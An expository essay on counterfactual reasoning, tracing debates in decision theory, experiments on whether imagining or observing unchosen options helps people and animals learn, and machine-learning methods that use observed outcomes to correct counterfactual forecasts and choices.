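These disputes are about which counterfactuals an agent should use. Chris Leong argues that any answer will be circular, because justifying a choice of counterfactuals requires using other counterfactuals. For example, we might reject crazy counterfactuals such as "if I publish this essay, the world will explode" because an agent who used them would do worse. That reason is itself a counterfactual about agents who reason differently, and to evaluate it we have to decide which possible situations to consider. Someone who starts with a strange set of possibilities will use that set to compare ways of reasoning, and will usually find that their own does best. Leong accepts this circularity because he thinks all justification eventually either becomes circular or stops without a reason.

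Critics reply that some circular arguments justify nothing. "You owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000" is no reason to pay. Others deny that counterfactuals are mysterious, and regard them as a model's ordinary outputs for inputs that nobody has observed. A model that predicts how far a ball will roll after a gentle kick can also calculate how far it would roll after a hard one, and the calculation is the same whether or not the hard kick happens. On this view, anyone who can predict needs almost nothing more to work out counterfactuals.

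This reply works well for the ball, and for McCarthy's skier, because the kick and the bent knees are inputs to the model. It doesn't help the agent in the five-and-ten problem, because that agent's action isn't an input to its model but follows from the code the model describes. For the reply to apply, somebody first has to decide to ignore part of what the model implies and treat the action as an input.

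Demski thinks this decision still needs an explanation. He calls an agent's estimates counterfactual if they remain well defined even for actions the agent knows it won't take. He thinks they should almost always agree with ordinary conditional expectations, but shouldn't respond to the kind of reasoning that stops the agent from crossing the troll's bridge. Demski and Garrabrant also reject the idea that calling counterfactuals subjective removes the problem, because intelligent agents evidently do *something* when they choose, and a theory should explain what that is.

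The circularity is also more limited than Leong suggests. An agent can check its estimates for the actions it takes against the results, without using counterfactuals. If it expected $5 and got $5, the estimate was right. It can discard a model that keeps failing this test, and test more of its estimates by trying more actions. But the program that values the $10 at nothing passes the test every time it takes the $5. To find the mistake, it has to try taking the $10, or have a reason to believe that what it has learned about money in other situations also applies to the $10.

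## Experiments with people and animals

People who have passed up an option, as that program passes up the $10, can still try to learn about it by imagining how it would have gone or by having somebody show them. Psychologists call both "counterfactual", but only being shown the outcome adds an observation. According to the no-gain theorem, an ideal reasoner gains nothing from imagining it. People are not ideal reasoners, so experiments are needed to find out whether imagining it helps them.

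### Imagining a better route

Yang and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, tested whether imagined alternatives help people learn a model of their surroundings. Participants guided an agent across a virtual desert of 8 by 3 tiles. Safe tiles were always sand, while each unsafe tile had an 80% chance on each trial of being quicksand, which slowed the agent down. Participants planned a whole route before watching the agent walk it, and saw whether a tile was sand or quicksand only when the agent stepped on it. Each trial paid 4 cents, minus 1 cent for every quicksand tile the agent stepped on. The start, the goal and the road blocks kept changing, so participants could not rely on one memorised route.

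The reasoning in this task is easy, but remembering which tile was which is hard. Seeing quicksand on a tile once proves that the tile is unsafe. If half of all tiles are unsafe, a tile that has shown sand once is still unsafe with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 1 in 6.

The first study, a pilot, had three groups of 20 people. Everyone crossed each of four deserts 15 times. One group did nothing else. After every crossing, people in the counterfactual group returned to a tile on their route and planned a better way to the goal, on the same day with the revealed tiles still in view. People in the hypothetical group planned a route from a new starting point on an imagined new day, which let the researchers separate the effects of hindsight and extra planning. Neither planning group found out how their imagined routes would have turned out.

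Participants improved with experience, but the counterfactual group had no clear advantage. It encountered an estimated 4.67 unsafe tiles on its real crossings, compared with 4.82 for the hypothetical group. On the statistical model's scale, this difference was −0.06, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the data) from −0.13 to 0.01. The difference from the group that only crossed the deserts was −0.01, with an interval from −0.066 to 0.043.

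Better knowledge might not affect the routes people choose, so the second study tested knowledge separately. Its 98 participants chose routes through two deserts, one group with counterfactual planning and the other without. This time the counterfactual group planned again from the original start. After each desert, everyone marked all 24 tiles as safe or unsafe.

| Second study: effect of counterfactual planning | Estimate | 95% interval |
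|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tiles on real routes (model scale) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Tiles marked correctly | 0.24 | −1.01 to 1.48 |
| Unsafe tiles a perfect planner would meet if it trusted the person's answers (model scale) | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.05 |

The last row suggests that people also didn't learn mostly about the tiles that matter for getting across.

In the second study, the imagined routes contained fewer unsafe tiles than the routes people had just taken, and Yang and Gerstenberg take this as a sign that participants made a serious effort. This result is probably weak evidence of what participants knew, because the quicksand from the last crossing was still on the screen and they could plan around it. The hypothetical group had to rely on memory, and its imagined routes contained about 3.33 unsafe tiles, compared with 3.49 for a planner who knew nothing about the individual tiles.

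These results rule out a large benefit in this task, but the second study is consistent with a gain of a tile or two out of 24. Yang and Gerstenberg suggest that planning on demand may have taken more effort than it was worth, and that people who weren't asked to imagine alternatives may have done so anyway. Their most convincing explanation is that a participant could do well just by avoiding tiles where she had seen quicksand, which required no further reasoning. In a poster about the work, they leave open whether imagined alternatives help people learn better policies, as opposed to better models.

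### Information and motivation

Many psychologists expected a benefit because of the *functional theory* of counterfactual thinking, which Neal Roese developed with several co-authors. According to this theory, thoughts about what might have happened mostly serve people's goals, and the most useful are *upward* counterfactuals, which compare what happened with something better.

Roese and Epstude (2017) distinguish two routes from a counterfactual thought to later behaviour. On the content-specific route, a person who gets wet thinks "I'd have stayed dry if I had brought an umbrella", and brings one next time. On the content-neutral route, the thought makes her feel bad, and the feeling makes her try harder in general, perhaps at something unrelated to rain. They also discuss critics who doubt that most counterfactuals have a form that helps people pursue goals, and who think the effects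 on behaviour may be mainly harmful.

Some evidence for the first route comes from reaction times. In an experiment described in *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* (2021), people read about a mishap such as spilled milk, then either read "I could have been more careful" or judged how often such things happened to them. Those who had read the counterfactual were quicker to say whether they would be more careful in future. This fits the theory, but the counterfactual and the later judgment both use the words "more careful", and this repetition could explain some of the speed. Intending to be more careful also may not lead to fewer mishaps.

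Hammell and Chan (2016), in *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking*, measured performance directly. In the first experiment, 42 students played three rounds of a video game in which they drew and aimed an imaginary bow. Between rounds, 14 of them spent two and a half minutes completing the sentence "My score in the game would have been better if…". Another 14 wrote about how their next score will be better, which psychologists call prefactual thinking. The remaining 14 drew pictures. In the second experiment, 42 other people did the same between attempts to balance on a wobble board.

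Both writing groups improved from each round to the next in both experiments. The people who drew improved only between the first two rounds of archery, and not at all on the balance board. The effect size for this difference in improvement (partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect accounts for after setting other effects aside) was 0.24 for archery and 0.29 for balance, both large by the usual standards of psychology.

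However, groups this small can differ by chance. In the practice trial on the wobble board, before anyone had written anything, the future counterfactual group averaged 10.0 seconds and the future drawing group averaged 5.3. Hammell and Chan found that this difference was not statistically reliable, but a group that includes some skilled balancers may also have more room to improve.

The comparison with drawing is a bigger problem. Hammell and Chan chose drawing to keep people from thinking about the task, so their experiments compare thinking about archery with thinking about something else. People in Yang and Gerstenberg's comparison group went straight on to the next crossing, with no unrelated task to distract them from the desert. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the two papers.

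There was also no reliable difference in improvement between the prefactual group, who looked forward using action conditionals, and the counterfactual group, who looked back using hindsight counterfactuals. Their thoughts did differ, however. According to figures in a correction by Hammell and Chan (2020), the prefactual group in the archery experiment wrote an average of 5.2 thoughts about things they could control and 0.8 about things they couldn't, while the counterfactual group wrote 4.2 and 2.7. If specific, usable ideas caused the improvement, the prefactual group might have been expected to improve more, as Hammell and Chan had predicted. That they didn't is weak evidence that motivation caused it instead, although an experiment with 14 people per group would rarely detect a moderate difference.

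### Near accidents

Like McCarthy's overtaking driver, pilots can learn from what almost happened, and they have stronger reasons to do so than students. Morris and Moore (2000), in *Lessons we don't learn*, analysed reports that experienced pilots had filed with NASA after dangerous incidents. They expected pilots to learn more if the pilots thought about how they themselves could have made the incident less dangerous. They also expected pilots who answered to superiors to have fewer such thoughts, because these thoughts are admissions of fault. The reports supported both expectations, as did experiments in which college students flew a simulator under different conditions of accountability.

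The pilots' reports describe real dangers, which a laboratory can't reproduce, but they don't establish that counterfactual thoughts produced the lessons. A pilot who writes "if I had checked the altimeter, we'd have been safe" has nearly written the lesson "I should check the altimeter." Conscientious pilots may also write more counterfactuals and more lessons. The simulator experiment is better evidence about accountability, which the experimenters controlled. They didn't control the students' thoughts, however, so accountability could have reduced learning in some other way, such as by making students nervous.

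People can also draw the wrong lesson from a counterfactual. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim (1999) asked people to generate counterfactuals about accidents and then choose a remedy. Many chose plans that dealt only with human error, even in a field where such plans didn't otherwise appeal to them. It is easier to imagine a pilot acting differently than to imagine a different runway, so if the runway was the real danger, counterfactual thinking could direct attention away from it.

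### Seeing what the other option paid

In all these studies, nobody knew for certain how the imagined alternative would have gone, but researchers who study learning from rewards usually tell people. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015), healthy volunteers in a brain scanner chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols. In some pairs, one symbol won money 75% of the time and the other 25%. In other pairs, the symbols lost money at those same rates. Volunteers always saw the result of the symbol they chose, and for half of the pairs they also saw what the other symbol would have given them.

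Volunteers chose the better symbol more often when they saw both results (F = 30.7, p < 0.001). They did about equally well at winning money and avoiding losses.

The extra information had an odd side effect, which emerged in a final test where volunteers chose between symbols from different pairs. The expected values in the paper imply stakes of 50 cents, which gives these averages:

| Symbol | Average result | Average of its pair | Difference |
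|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5¢ | +25¢ | +12.5¢ |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5¢ | +25¢ | −12.5¢ |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5¢ | −25¢ | +12.5¢ |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5¢ | −25¢ | −12.5¢ |

Volunteers choosing among symbols for which they had seen both results picked the one that loses 25% of the time more often than the one that wins 25% of the time, although the first is worth 25 cents less. Palminteri and colleagues explain this with a model in which people value each symbol relative to the average of its pair, as in the last column. Seeing both results makes that average easier to learn, so it improved the choices the volunteers were practising but worsened a comparison they hadn't expected. An agent with one fixed task needs to know only which action is best in each situation, and the volunteers seem to have stored roughly that.

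Other studies also found that learners use results of this kind. Boorman and colleagues (2011), in *Counterfactual Choice and Learning in a Neural Network*, found that a model that learns from the results of both chosen and unchosen options fits people's choices better than one that learns only from the chosen option. *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* (2023) reports that monkeys also respond to what they see of the unchosen option. *Learning* (2011) describes an experiment by Abe and Lee in which macaques played a form of rock-paper-scissors against a computer and adjusted their play to the rewards they could have had.

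This may involve little counterfactual reasoning. The computer can show both results because it draws both, and the choice doesn't affect either draw. By contrast, when a patient takes one treatment, nobody can see what would have happened with the other. A bystander who chose neither symbol would learn as much from the screen as the volunteer by keeping a separate average for each symbol. The experiment can't show whether the volunteer ever imagines having chosen the other symbol.

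### Missed gains as a learning signal

A missed gain can be painful, which keeping averages doesn't explain. If people compare what they got with what they could have had, the comparison could act as a separate learning signal. In *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task*, Lohrenz and colleagues (2007) looked for such a signal in 54 people who played an investment game in a scanner. In each round, players used a slider to choose how much of their money to invest, then saw the market rise or fall.

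A *prediction error* is the difference between the reward a person received and the reward she expected. A *fictive error* is the difference between the reward she received and one she could have received. Suppose two players have $100 each and the market rises by 10%. One player invested $20 and gained $2, and the other invested $80 and gained $8. Each could have gained $10 by investing all $100, so their fictive errors are $8 and $2.

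Fictive errors strongly predicted how players changed their investments, with larger errors leading to larger changes. The errors also correlated with activity in brain regions that receive dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. According to the review *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, one of these regions was the ventral caudate.

The players' behaviour alone would not prove that they compared outcomes. An investor might simply move his slider halfway to the top after any rise, adding $40 if he started from $20 and $10 if he started from $80. His changes would be in the same proportion as the fictive errors, 4 to 1, even if he never considered what he had missed. The scans give a second source of evidence, but a correlation in the brain doesn't show that the signal guides the choice. *Smokers' brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*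 (Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague, 2008) reports a case from the same kind of game in which the signal was present but did not guide choices.

Feelings may be part of what makes the fictive error signal effective. Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, studied players who used reappraisal, which means reinterpreting a situation to change how one feels about it. Reappraisal weakened the influence of fictive errors on investment but not that of ordinary prediction errors. This would be hard to explain if a missed gain were only information about the market, unless reappraisal also made players pay less attention to it.

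A signal of a missed gain can change people's choices without improving them. In *Ventral striatal signal changes represent missed opportunities and predict future choice*, volunteers took more risk after rounds in which they had missed a large gain. If a market's last move doesn't help predict its next one, a player who reacts to a missed gain is reacting to noise. Regret also doesn't always teach people to avoid the choices they regret. Nicolle, Bach and colleagues (2011) found that, early in a gambling task, people tended to repeat the kind of choice they had reason to regret. They compare this to gamblers chasing their losses.

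Most choices have too many alternatives for people to react to all of them. Nussenbaum and Daw (2025), in *Good and consequential counterfactual outcomes are prioritized during learning*, tested 69 participants and found that they gave the most weight to alternatives with large stakes and to those that were better than the chosen option. This is sensible when time is limited, since these alternatives are the most likely to change a later decision.

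### Rats that pass up a good offer

Rats can't report regret, so Steiner and Redish (2014), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, arranged situations that ought to produce it. Four rats ran around a loop with four feeders, each offering a different flavour of food. When a rat reached a feeder, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait there, from 1 second up to 30 or 45. The rat could wait or move on. A session lasted an hour, so waiting at one feeder left less time for the others. Each rat would usually wait up to a certain limit for each flavour, which showed how much it valued that flavour.

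Sometimes a rat skipped an offer within its limit and then met one over the limit, so by its own standards it had made a mistake. Steiner and Redish compared these cases with two others that should cause only disappointment.

| Case | First offer | What the rat did | Second offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Good | Skipped it | Bad |
| Control 1 | Good | Waited and ate | Bad |
| Control 2 | Bad | Skipped it | Bad |

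In the regret case, rats tended to stop and look back towards the feeder they had passed. The researchers recorded 951 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and 633 in the ventral striatum, two regions that are active when animals evaluate rewards. They used the firing patterns to estimate which part of the loop the neurons represented at each moment. In the regret case, the neurons most strongly represented the entrance to the previous feeder, where the rat had made its decision, and only weakly represented the missed food.

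The rats were also more willing to wait for the bad offer than in either control, and when they got the food they spent 15 seconds on it instead of the usual 25.

This is good evidence that rats retain something about an option they have turned down, but weaker evidence that it affects their next choice. The difference in waiting was clear only against control 1 (p = 0.01), where the rat had just eaten and may have been less hungry. Against control 2, where the rat had skipped a meal as in the regret case, p was 0.06. Rats that waited in the regret case also had stronger neural traces of the previous feeder than rats that moved on, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in both regions. The experiment also did not assign rats to skip good offers. A rat may have skipped one because it was briefly distracted or because its tastes had temporarily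 shifted, and either could affect what it did next.

If regret did make the rats wait, it led them to accept an offer they would normally refuse, so it didn't make them choose better by their own standards. They also had nothing to learn about the next offer, because the researchers drew each delay independently.

### Where the gains come from

Yang and Gerstenberg's null result is compatible with the no-gain theorem but doesn't confirm it. The theorem concerns ideal reasoners, whereas these participants had forgotten much of their evidence and so could have improved a lot. Imagining another route didn't help because it gave them no new sightings of quicksand and apparently didn't help them remember the ones they had forgotten.

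New information is the best-supported source of gains. When people see the outcome of the option they didn't choose, they make better choices, as theories of learning predict. None of these experiments gives comparable evidence that imagination improves a person's knowledge by reorganising it. That could still happen where people know the rules but haven't worked out what follows from them. For example, a chess player knows how every piece moves, but by going back over a game she lost, she may discover a defence she overlooked. There was nothing like this to discover in the desert, and Hammell and Chan didn't test what their archers knew.

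Motivation, better ideas about how to aim, or just two and a half minutes of attention to the task could explain the improvement at archery and balancing. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a group that only recalls what happened, a test of knowledge before any further practice, and an unrelated task at the end.

| If the gain comes from | Knowledge test | Unrelated task | People who only recall the facts |
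|---|---|---|---|
| New conclusions from old experience | Better | No change | Gain less |
| Attention to what happened | Better | No change | Gain as much |
| Greater effort | Little change | Better | Gain less, if recalling the facts is less upsetting |

Even this design is imperfect, because researchers cannot stop people in the recall group from imagining alternatives. Researchers cannot ask a rat to think back, but they could disrupt the neural trace of the skipped feeder and see whether the rat still waits for the bad offer.

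## Experiments with learning machines

With a simulator, a researcher can rerun an event with a different action but the same hidden conditions, and so learn the right answer to a counterfactual question. This is impossible with a rat, which can't be put back at a feeder it skipped with everything else unchanged. The experiments in *Counterfactual World Models* use such reruns to test whether a program can work out what another action would have led to, and whether the answer helps it choose.

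### Reusing a surprise

In the paper's main example, a boat picks a heading while an unseen current pushes it. A program has learned from recorded trips where each heading leads on average. Suppose it predicts that heading A will take the boat 10 metres east and that heading B will take it 4 metres east. The boat takes heading A and ends up 13 metres east. To estimate where B would have led, the program adds the predicted difference between the headings to the observed result:

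estimate for B = observed result of A + (prediction for B − prediction for A) = 13 + (4 − 10) = 7.

Like the shop that carried over its 10 extra sales to a new price, the program carries over the extra 3 metres. It never works out what the current was. This shortcut for the abduction step is exact if the disturbance adds the same amount for every action.

The program's estimate is wrong if the disturbance scales the effect of an action. Suppose the program expects commands to work in full, but a worn motor delivers only 80% of each one. A command to move 10 metres moves the boat 8, so the program subtracts the same 2 metres and estimates that a command to move 20 metres would have moved it 18, when it would have moved 16.

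Records of ordinary trips can't establish which kind of disturbance is present, just as experiments on X and Y couldn't separate models A and B. Wider scatter in the results after larger commands is a warning sign, because it suggests that the disturbance scales the command. But equal scatter after large and small commands doesn't prove that the shortcut is safe.

The researchers therefore assume that, over a short time, a propeller and a current push the boat separately, and each changes the effect of the other only by first moving the boat. Under this assumption, they prove that the share of the disturbance's effect that the shortcut fails to explain shrinks with the square of the duration. Once the duration is short enough, halving it cuts the unexplained share to about a quarter.

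### Better forecasts

The researchers tested the shortcut in simulations of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm, a device that carries a glass of water, and an underwater vehicle. The program received only camera images. An existing vision network turned each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict the next list from the current one and the action. A third network converted the lists into positions and angles. All the training data came from events as they actually happened, and the researchers used the replays only for scoring.

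The scores give the share of the variation in the true counterfactual results that each forecast explained. These are the ranges for every environment except the underwater vehicle:

| Forecast of what another action would have led to | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 38–46% |
| True simulator, without the observed result | 49–51% |
| Trained network plus the observed result | 86–96% |
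| The observed result, unchanged | 7–44% |
| Trained network plus a result from a different disturbance | −15% to 6% |

A negative score means that always guessing the average would have been better. The last two rows rule out simple explanations of the improvement, since copying the result isn't enough and a result from the wrong disturbance makes predictions worse. The underwater vehicle was harder, and needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

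The true simulator scores only about 50% because the researchers made the hidden disturbances account for about half of the variation. If the disturbances accounted for less, knowing the observed result would improve predictions less.

Correcting the forecasts makes them more accurate but does not make the program learn more efficiently from data. For the robot hand, the corrected forecasts explained 70% of the variation after training on 819 recorded episodes, while the network alone explained 38% after training on eight times as many. More data could not have closed this gap, because even a perfect model that ignores the result can explain at most 49%.

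Improving the network's ordinary predictions didn't always improve its counterfactuals either. In a simulation where a robot pushes a block, the researchers chose network settings that cut the error in ordinary predictions by 8%, but the corrected score fell from 84% to 77%. The shortcut relies on the network to predict accurately how the outcomes of two actions differ, and that prediction can get worse even as the network gets better at predicting the rest of the picture.

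### Better choices in hindsight

A separate experiment tested whether the improved forecasts lead to better choices:

1. The researchers draw an action at random, run the event with a hidden disturbance, and record the result.
2. They choose as the goal the result that another random action would have had in the same event, so the goal is always within reach.
3. The planner looks for a command that should reach the goal. It tries 256 commands, keeps the best 32, draws new commands near those, and continues for four rounds.
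4. The researchers replay the event with the chosen command, the same starting state and the same disturbance. The planner succeeds if the result is within 0.2 standard deviations of the goal.

| Success in hindsight | Trained network alone | True simulator, result unseen | Trained network plus the observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | 11% | 15% | 37% |
| Ball-in-cup | 10% | 15% | 60% |
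| Robot arm | 11% | 14% | 69% |
| Underwater vehicle | 18% | 23% | 50% |
| Glass of water | 13% | 19% | 62% |

The pattern was the same with a second vision network. Across both networks, the corrected planner succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the trained network alone and 14–23% for the planner with the true simulator. These success rates are much lower than the forecast scores because the target is small. A forecast that explains 86% of the variation still has a typical error of nearly 0.4 standard deviations, about twice the tolerance.

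The corrected planner outperformed the one using the true simulator, even though its model was imperfect, but only the corrected planner was given the event's outcome. When the researchers told the simulator's planner what the disturbance was, it succeeded every time. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing the outcome, and doesn't compare this way of using the outcome with others. The planner without the outcome also minimized the average squared distance from the goal, which isn't quite the same as hitting the target as often as possible.

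These choices also concern an event that is already over. An agent outside a simulator can't return to the same moment with the same current, so the researchers also tried the correction in other situations. The results for the ball-in-cup toy were as follows.

| Situation | Success without the correction | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Third attempt at the same event | 11% | 86% |
| Three new steps, with one fault throughout | 9% | 22% |
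| Three new steps, with a fresh disturbance each time | 7% | 7% |
| Three new steps, with no disturbance | 37% | 24% |

Across the environments, three attempts at the same event raised success to 51–97%. When a fault persisted, the correction raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When the disturbances were new, it changed success by between −4 and +6 percentage points, as expected if hindsight improves forecasts only when background factors persist.

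With no disturbance, the correction lowered success by 4 to 15 points. The surprise then consists of the network's own errors, and the error in one state poorly predicts the error in the next. The correction still helped on repeated attempts at the same event, where the same error recurs.

In the test with a lasting fault, the comparison network received only the latest image, so it had no memory from which to detect the fault. In principle, a forecaster with a memory could learn about the fault from earlier steps without any counterfactual. In a separate test of forecasts, where half of the disturbance carried over from step to step, the researchers gave the network up to three images and its past actions. Its score changed by only about 2 points in either direction. An explicit correction may therefore be useful in practice because trained networks don't always extract the information in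 their history.

### Where the shortcut fails

The shortcut did badly when objects came into contact. In the block-pushing task, a small disturbance can determine whether the robot touches the block. Even with exact averages from the simulator, the corrected forecasts explained between −44% and 6% of the variation in the block's motion, while forecasts made without using the result explained 20–39%. The correction also made forecasts worse when a fault scaled every command of the robot hand. The trained network explained about 41% of the variation on its own and about −12% with the correction.

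What the program adds and subtracts also matters. Adding the predicted difference to the boat's position works well. But adding the difference between two average pictures to the observed picture leaves a dark imprint where the boat was and a blurred copy where it should be, instead of moving the boat.

A current that differs from place to place makes the shortcut less accurate, because another heading would have taken the boat into different water. When the eddies were five boat lengths across, even exact averages left 8% of the disturbance's effect unexplained, and when the eddies were 1.25 boat lengths across, they left 49%. Changes over time made almost no difference, because the boat would meet the current at the same moment on every heading compared.

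### A car from a side street

Video models for self-driving cars raise the same problem on a larger scale. Given a few seconds of video and a planned path, they generate what the car's camera would record next. The developers of one such model, Vista, claim it has a "counterfactual reasoning ability". Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, using 186 cases in the driving simulator CARLA.

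In a typical case, a car pulls out of a side street. The researchers ask what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated, braked or stopped. They run each case three times:

1. The driver follows the original path and the car pulls out. This is the recorded event.
2. The driver follows the alternative path and the car pulls out as before. This is the right answer.
3. The driver follows the alternative path and the car stays where it is.

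All three runs share their first one and a half seconds, and the models have to generate the next second. An image-recognition network measures how similar each generated video is to the third run and to the right answer. A score of 0 means the video matches the third run perfectly on this measure, 1 means it matches the right answer perfectly, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both.

On this scale, Vista scored 0.38 and a second model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31. Their videos looked fluent but often left out the car that pulled out. The models were given only the first second and a half, when nothing yet showed that the car would do so.

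Zhang and colleagues then gave the same models the rest of the recording. Their procedure estimates how far away each recorded pixel is, places the pixels in a three-dimensional scene, and works out how the scene would look from the alternative path. The video model fills in only what the original camera did not record. The scores rose to 0.70 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld, and the generated frames were also much closer to the correct ones on a measure of visual difference.

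Most of this gain came from the geometry. Moving the recorded pixels to the new viewpoint and filling the gaps with the model's original video were enough on their own to reach scores of 0.68 and 0.67. The experiment therefore shows that the missing evidence mattered, but not that the video models can reason from it.

The researchers also deliberately supplied the wrong evidence. With frames from half a second too early, scores fell to about 0.4. With frames from a different case of the same type, they stayed at 0.62 and 0.64, close to the 0.66 and 0.67 that the matching frames achieved in that test. Evidently, a video can get a high main score if it shows some car pulling out, even if it is the wrong car on the wrong street. The measure of visual difference detected the substitution, so readers need to consider both measures together.

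The procedure was least successful when a car ahead braked, with scores of 0.59 and 0.55. It also assumes that nobody else reacts to the driver's new path. That is reasonable for about a second, but over a longer period a pedestrian who would have stopped might keep walking in the generated video. Both models also worked with simulated scenes, which look different from their training videos.

All of these scores measure forecasts, and no car used the forecasts to choose an action. The original models can still be useful for planning despite the failure. A driver deciding what to do has no recording of what happens next, so she needs an action conditional, a prediction of what will happen if she takes a given action, which these models produce. They fall short when an investigator asks whether braking would have prevented a particular accident.

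Earlier programs also used a record in this way. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing and colleagues (2018) proposed searching for a better policy by estimating how it would have done in past episodes, instead of in episodes generated from scratch by a model. *Counterfactual World Models* groups their method with those that get the link between actual and alternative results from a known simulator or from paired observations. An agent seldom has either outside a simulation, so the newer work tries to replace them with a physical assumption.

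### The gambler's inclination

An agent can also have evidence about hidden conditions before it acts. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) studied a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In their example, a casino has two slot machines. Two hidden factors, one of which is whether the player is drunk, influence both which machine the player is inclined to choose and how likely each machine is to pay.

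A simplified version with invented rates shows the effect. Suppose half of the players are inclined towards each machine.

| | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player inclined towards machine 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Player inclined towards machine 2 | 60% | 20% |
| All players, assigned at random | 40% | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination when choosing between two machines win 20% of the time. An inspector who assigns players at random finds that both machines pay out 40% of the time, so neither seems better. But a player who always chooses the machine she is not inclined to play wins 60% of the time.

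The baseline is Thompson sampling, a standard learning method. It draws a plausible payoff rate for each machine from its current estimates, plays the machine with the higher draw, and updates the estimates. Because it keeps only one estimate per machine, it can't win more than 40% of its plays here, and it falls another 200 wins behind the best policy with every 1,000 plays. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the causal version keeps a separate estimate for each combination of inclination and action, so it can learn to play against the inclination.

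This improves the program's choices, and old records can also speed up its learning. The casino's records already show how often players win when they follow their inclination, so the program needs to learn only the other two rates. It can even calculate them, using the same subtraction that Mueller and Pearl later used to find out which men a drug would save. If half of the players on machine 1 win 20% of the time and the overall win rate is 40%, the other half must win 60% of the time.

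A randomised experiment on its own can lose the player's intention, because the experimenter replaces her decision with a random one, as a reviewer of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* for the NIPS conference pointed out. The experimenter can record the intention by asking the player which machine she wants before assigning one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a method of this kind, called counterfactual randomization, and extends the use of intentions to decisions with many steps. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) studied which counterfactual quantities an experimenter can sample directly. The experimenter can observe how a player who wanted machine 1 does on machine 2, but never how the same play would have gone on both.

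The causal version estimates how a player who was going to choose machine 1 would do on machine 2. Although this question sounds counterfactual, a program that recorded the player's stated inclination could learn the same policy from action conditionals alone, because the inclination is an ordinary characteristic of the player, as it was for Mueller and Pearl's patients. The idea that the inclination was worth recording came from the theory.

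The idea is harder to apply in a hospital. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) considers patients instead of gamblers, and argues that a program often can't overrule a patient or doctor, or would act unethically if it did. It proposes learning instead from whether patients take the treatment the program recommends, because that also gives some information about their hidden circumstances.

### Programs that learn from their own actions

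A program can also go wrong by treating its own action as evidence when it isn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) discusses this problem, which arises when a program that has learned to continue sequences, as language models do, starts to act by writing the next action itself.

In the invented drug population from the beginning, for example, doctors usually gave the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a sign that they were resistant and would survive it. As a result, 74% of the patients who took it were resistant. Suppose a program has learned to continue these patients' files, which leave out blood pressure. When it reads that a doctor prescribed the drug, it should raise the probability that the patient is resistant from 25% to 74%.

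Now the program prescribes. It writes "took the drug" in a new patient's file because doctors often wrote this, then reads the file, including its own entry, to predict what comes next. If it treats its entry like a doctor's, it again puts the chance that she is resistant at 74%, although nobody has examined her and the chance is still 25%. It may then prescribe a second dose, as a doctor would for a resistant patient.

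Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the program's own actions as interventions. After prescribing the drug, the program leaves its estimate at 25%. It still learns from what happens next. If the patient survives, it can conclude that she is resistant, because the drug kills everybody else. Designers can encourage the program to treat its actions this way by letting it act during training and then correcting it with what an expert would have done at the same point.

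The gambler's inclination is evidence of the hidden conditions because they helped to produce it. A doctor's *proposed* prescription is evidence for the same reason, and remains so even if the program makes the final decision. The program's entry provides no such evidence, because it doesn't depend on anything about the patient.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a resulting trade-off between autonomy and optimality, in which a system that discards human input may perform worse. In the drug population, a program that replaces the doctors and can't measure blood pressure does best by giving the drug to nobody, and 40% of patients survive. If the program first learns what a doctor would prescribe, it should follow the advice. The doctors propose the drug for 29% of patients, of whom 74% survive, while 32% of the others survive without it. Overall survival is then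 0.29 × 74% + 0.71 × 32%, or about 44%.

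## Agent designs: planning with counterfactual models

A program that takes over from the doctors has to choose a treatment, see the result, and choose again for the next patient. Most agents that plan repeat a loop of this kind:

1. Propose some actions.
2. Use the world model to predict what would follow from each one.
3. Score the predicted outcomes with the utility function.
4. Take the action with the highest expected utility.
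5. Observe what happens.
6. Update the world model.

The predictions in step 2 are action conditionals. A hindsight counterfactual can enter at step 6, once the agent has a result to explain.

A boat's program predicts that heading A will carry it 10 metres east and heading B will carry it 4. The boat has to reach a buoy 8 metres east, and it loses one unit of utility for each metre by which it misses. Heading A should miss by 2 metres and B by 4, so the boat takes A, but a current carries it 13 metres east and it misses by 5. If the predicted 10 metres was an average of nine earlier trips, the simplest update raises it to 10.3, and A still looks better for the next trip from the same place. But the program could also calculate that B would have carried the boat 7 metres east on the trip it has just made. If the same current is still running, B will now miss by only 1 metre, so the boat should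 switch.

If the current changes from trip to trip, though, the answer gives it no reason to switch.

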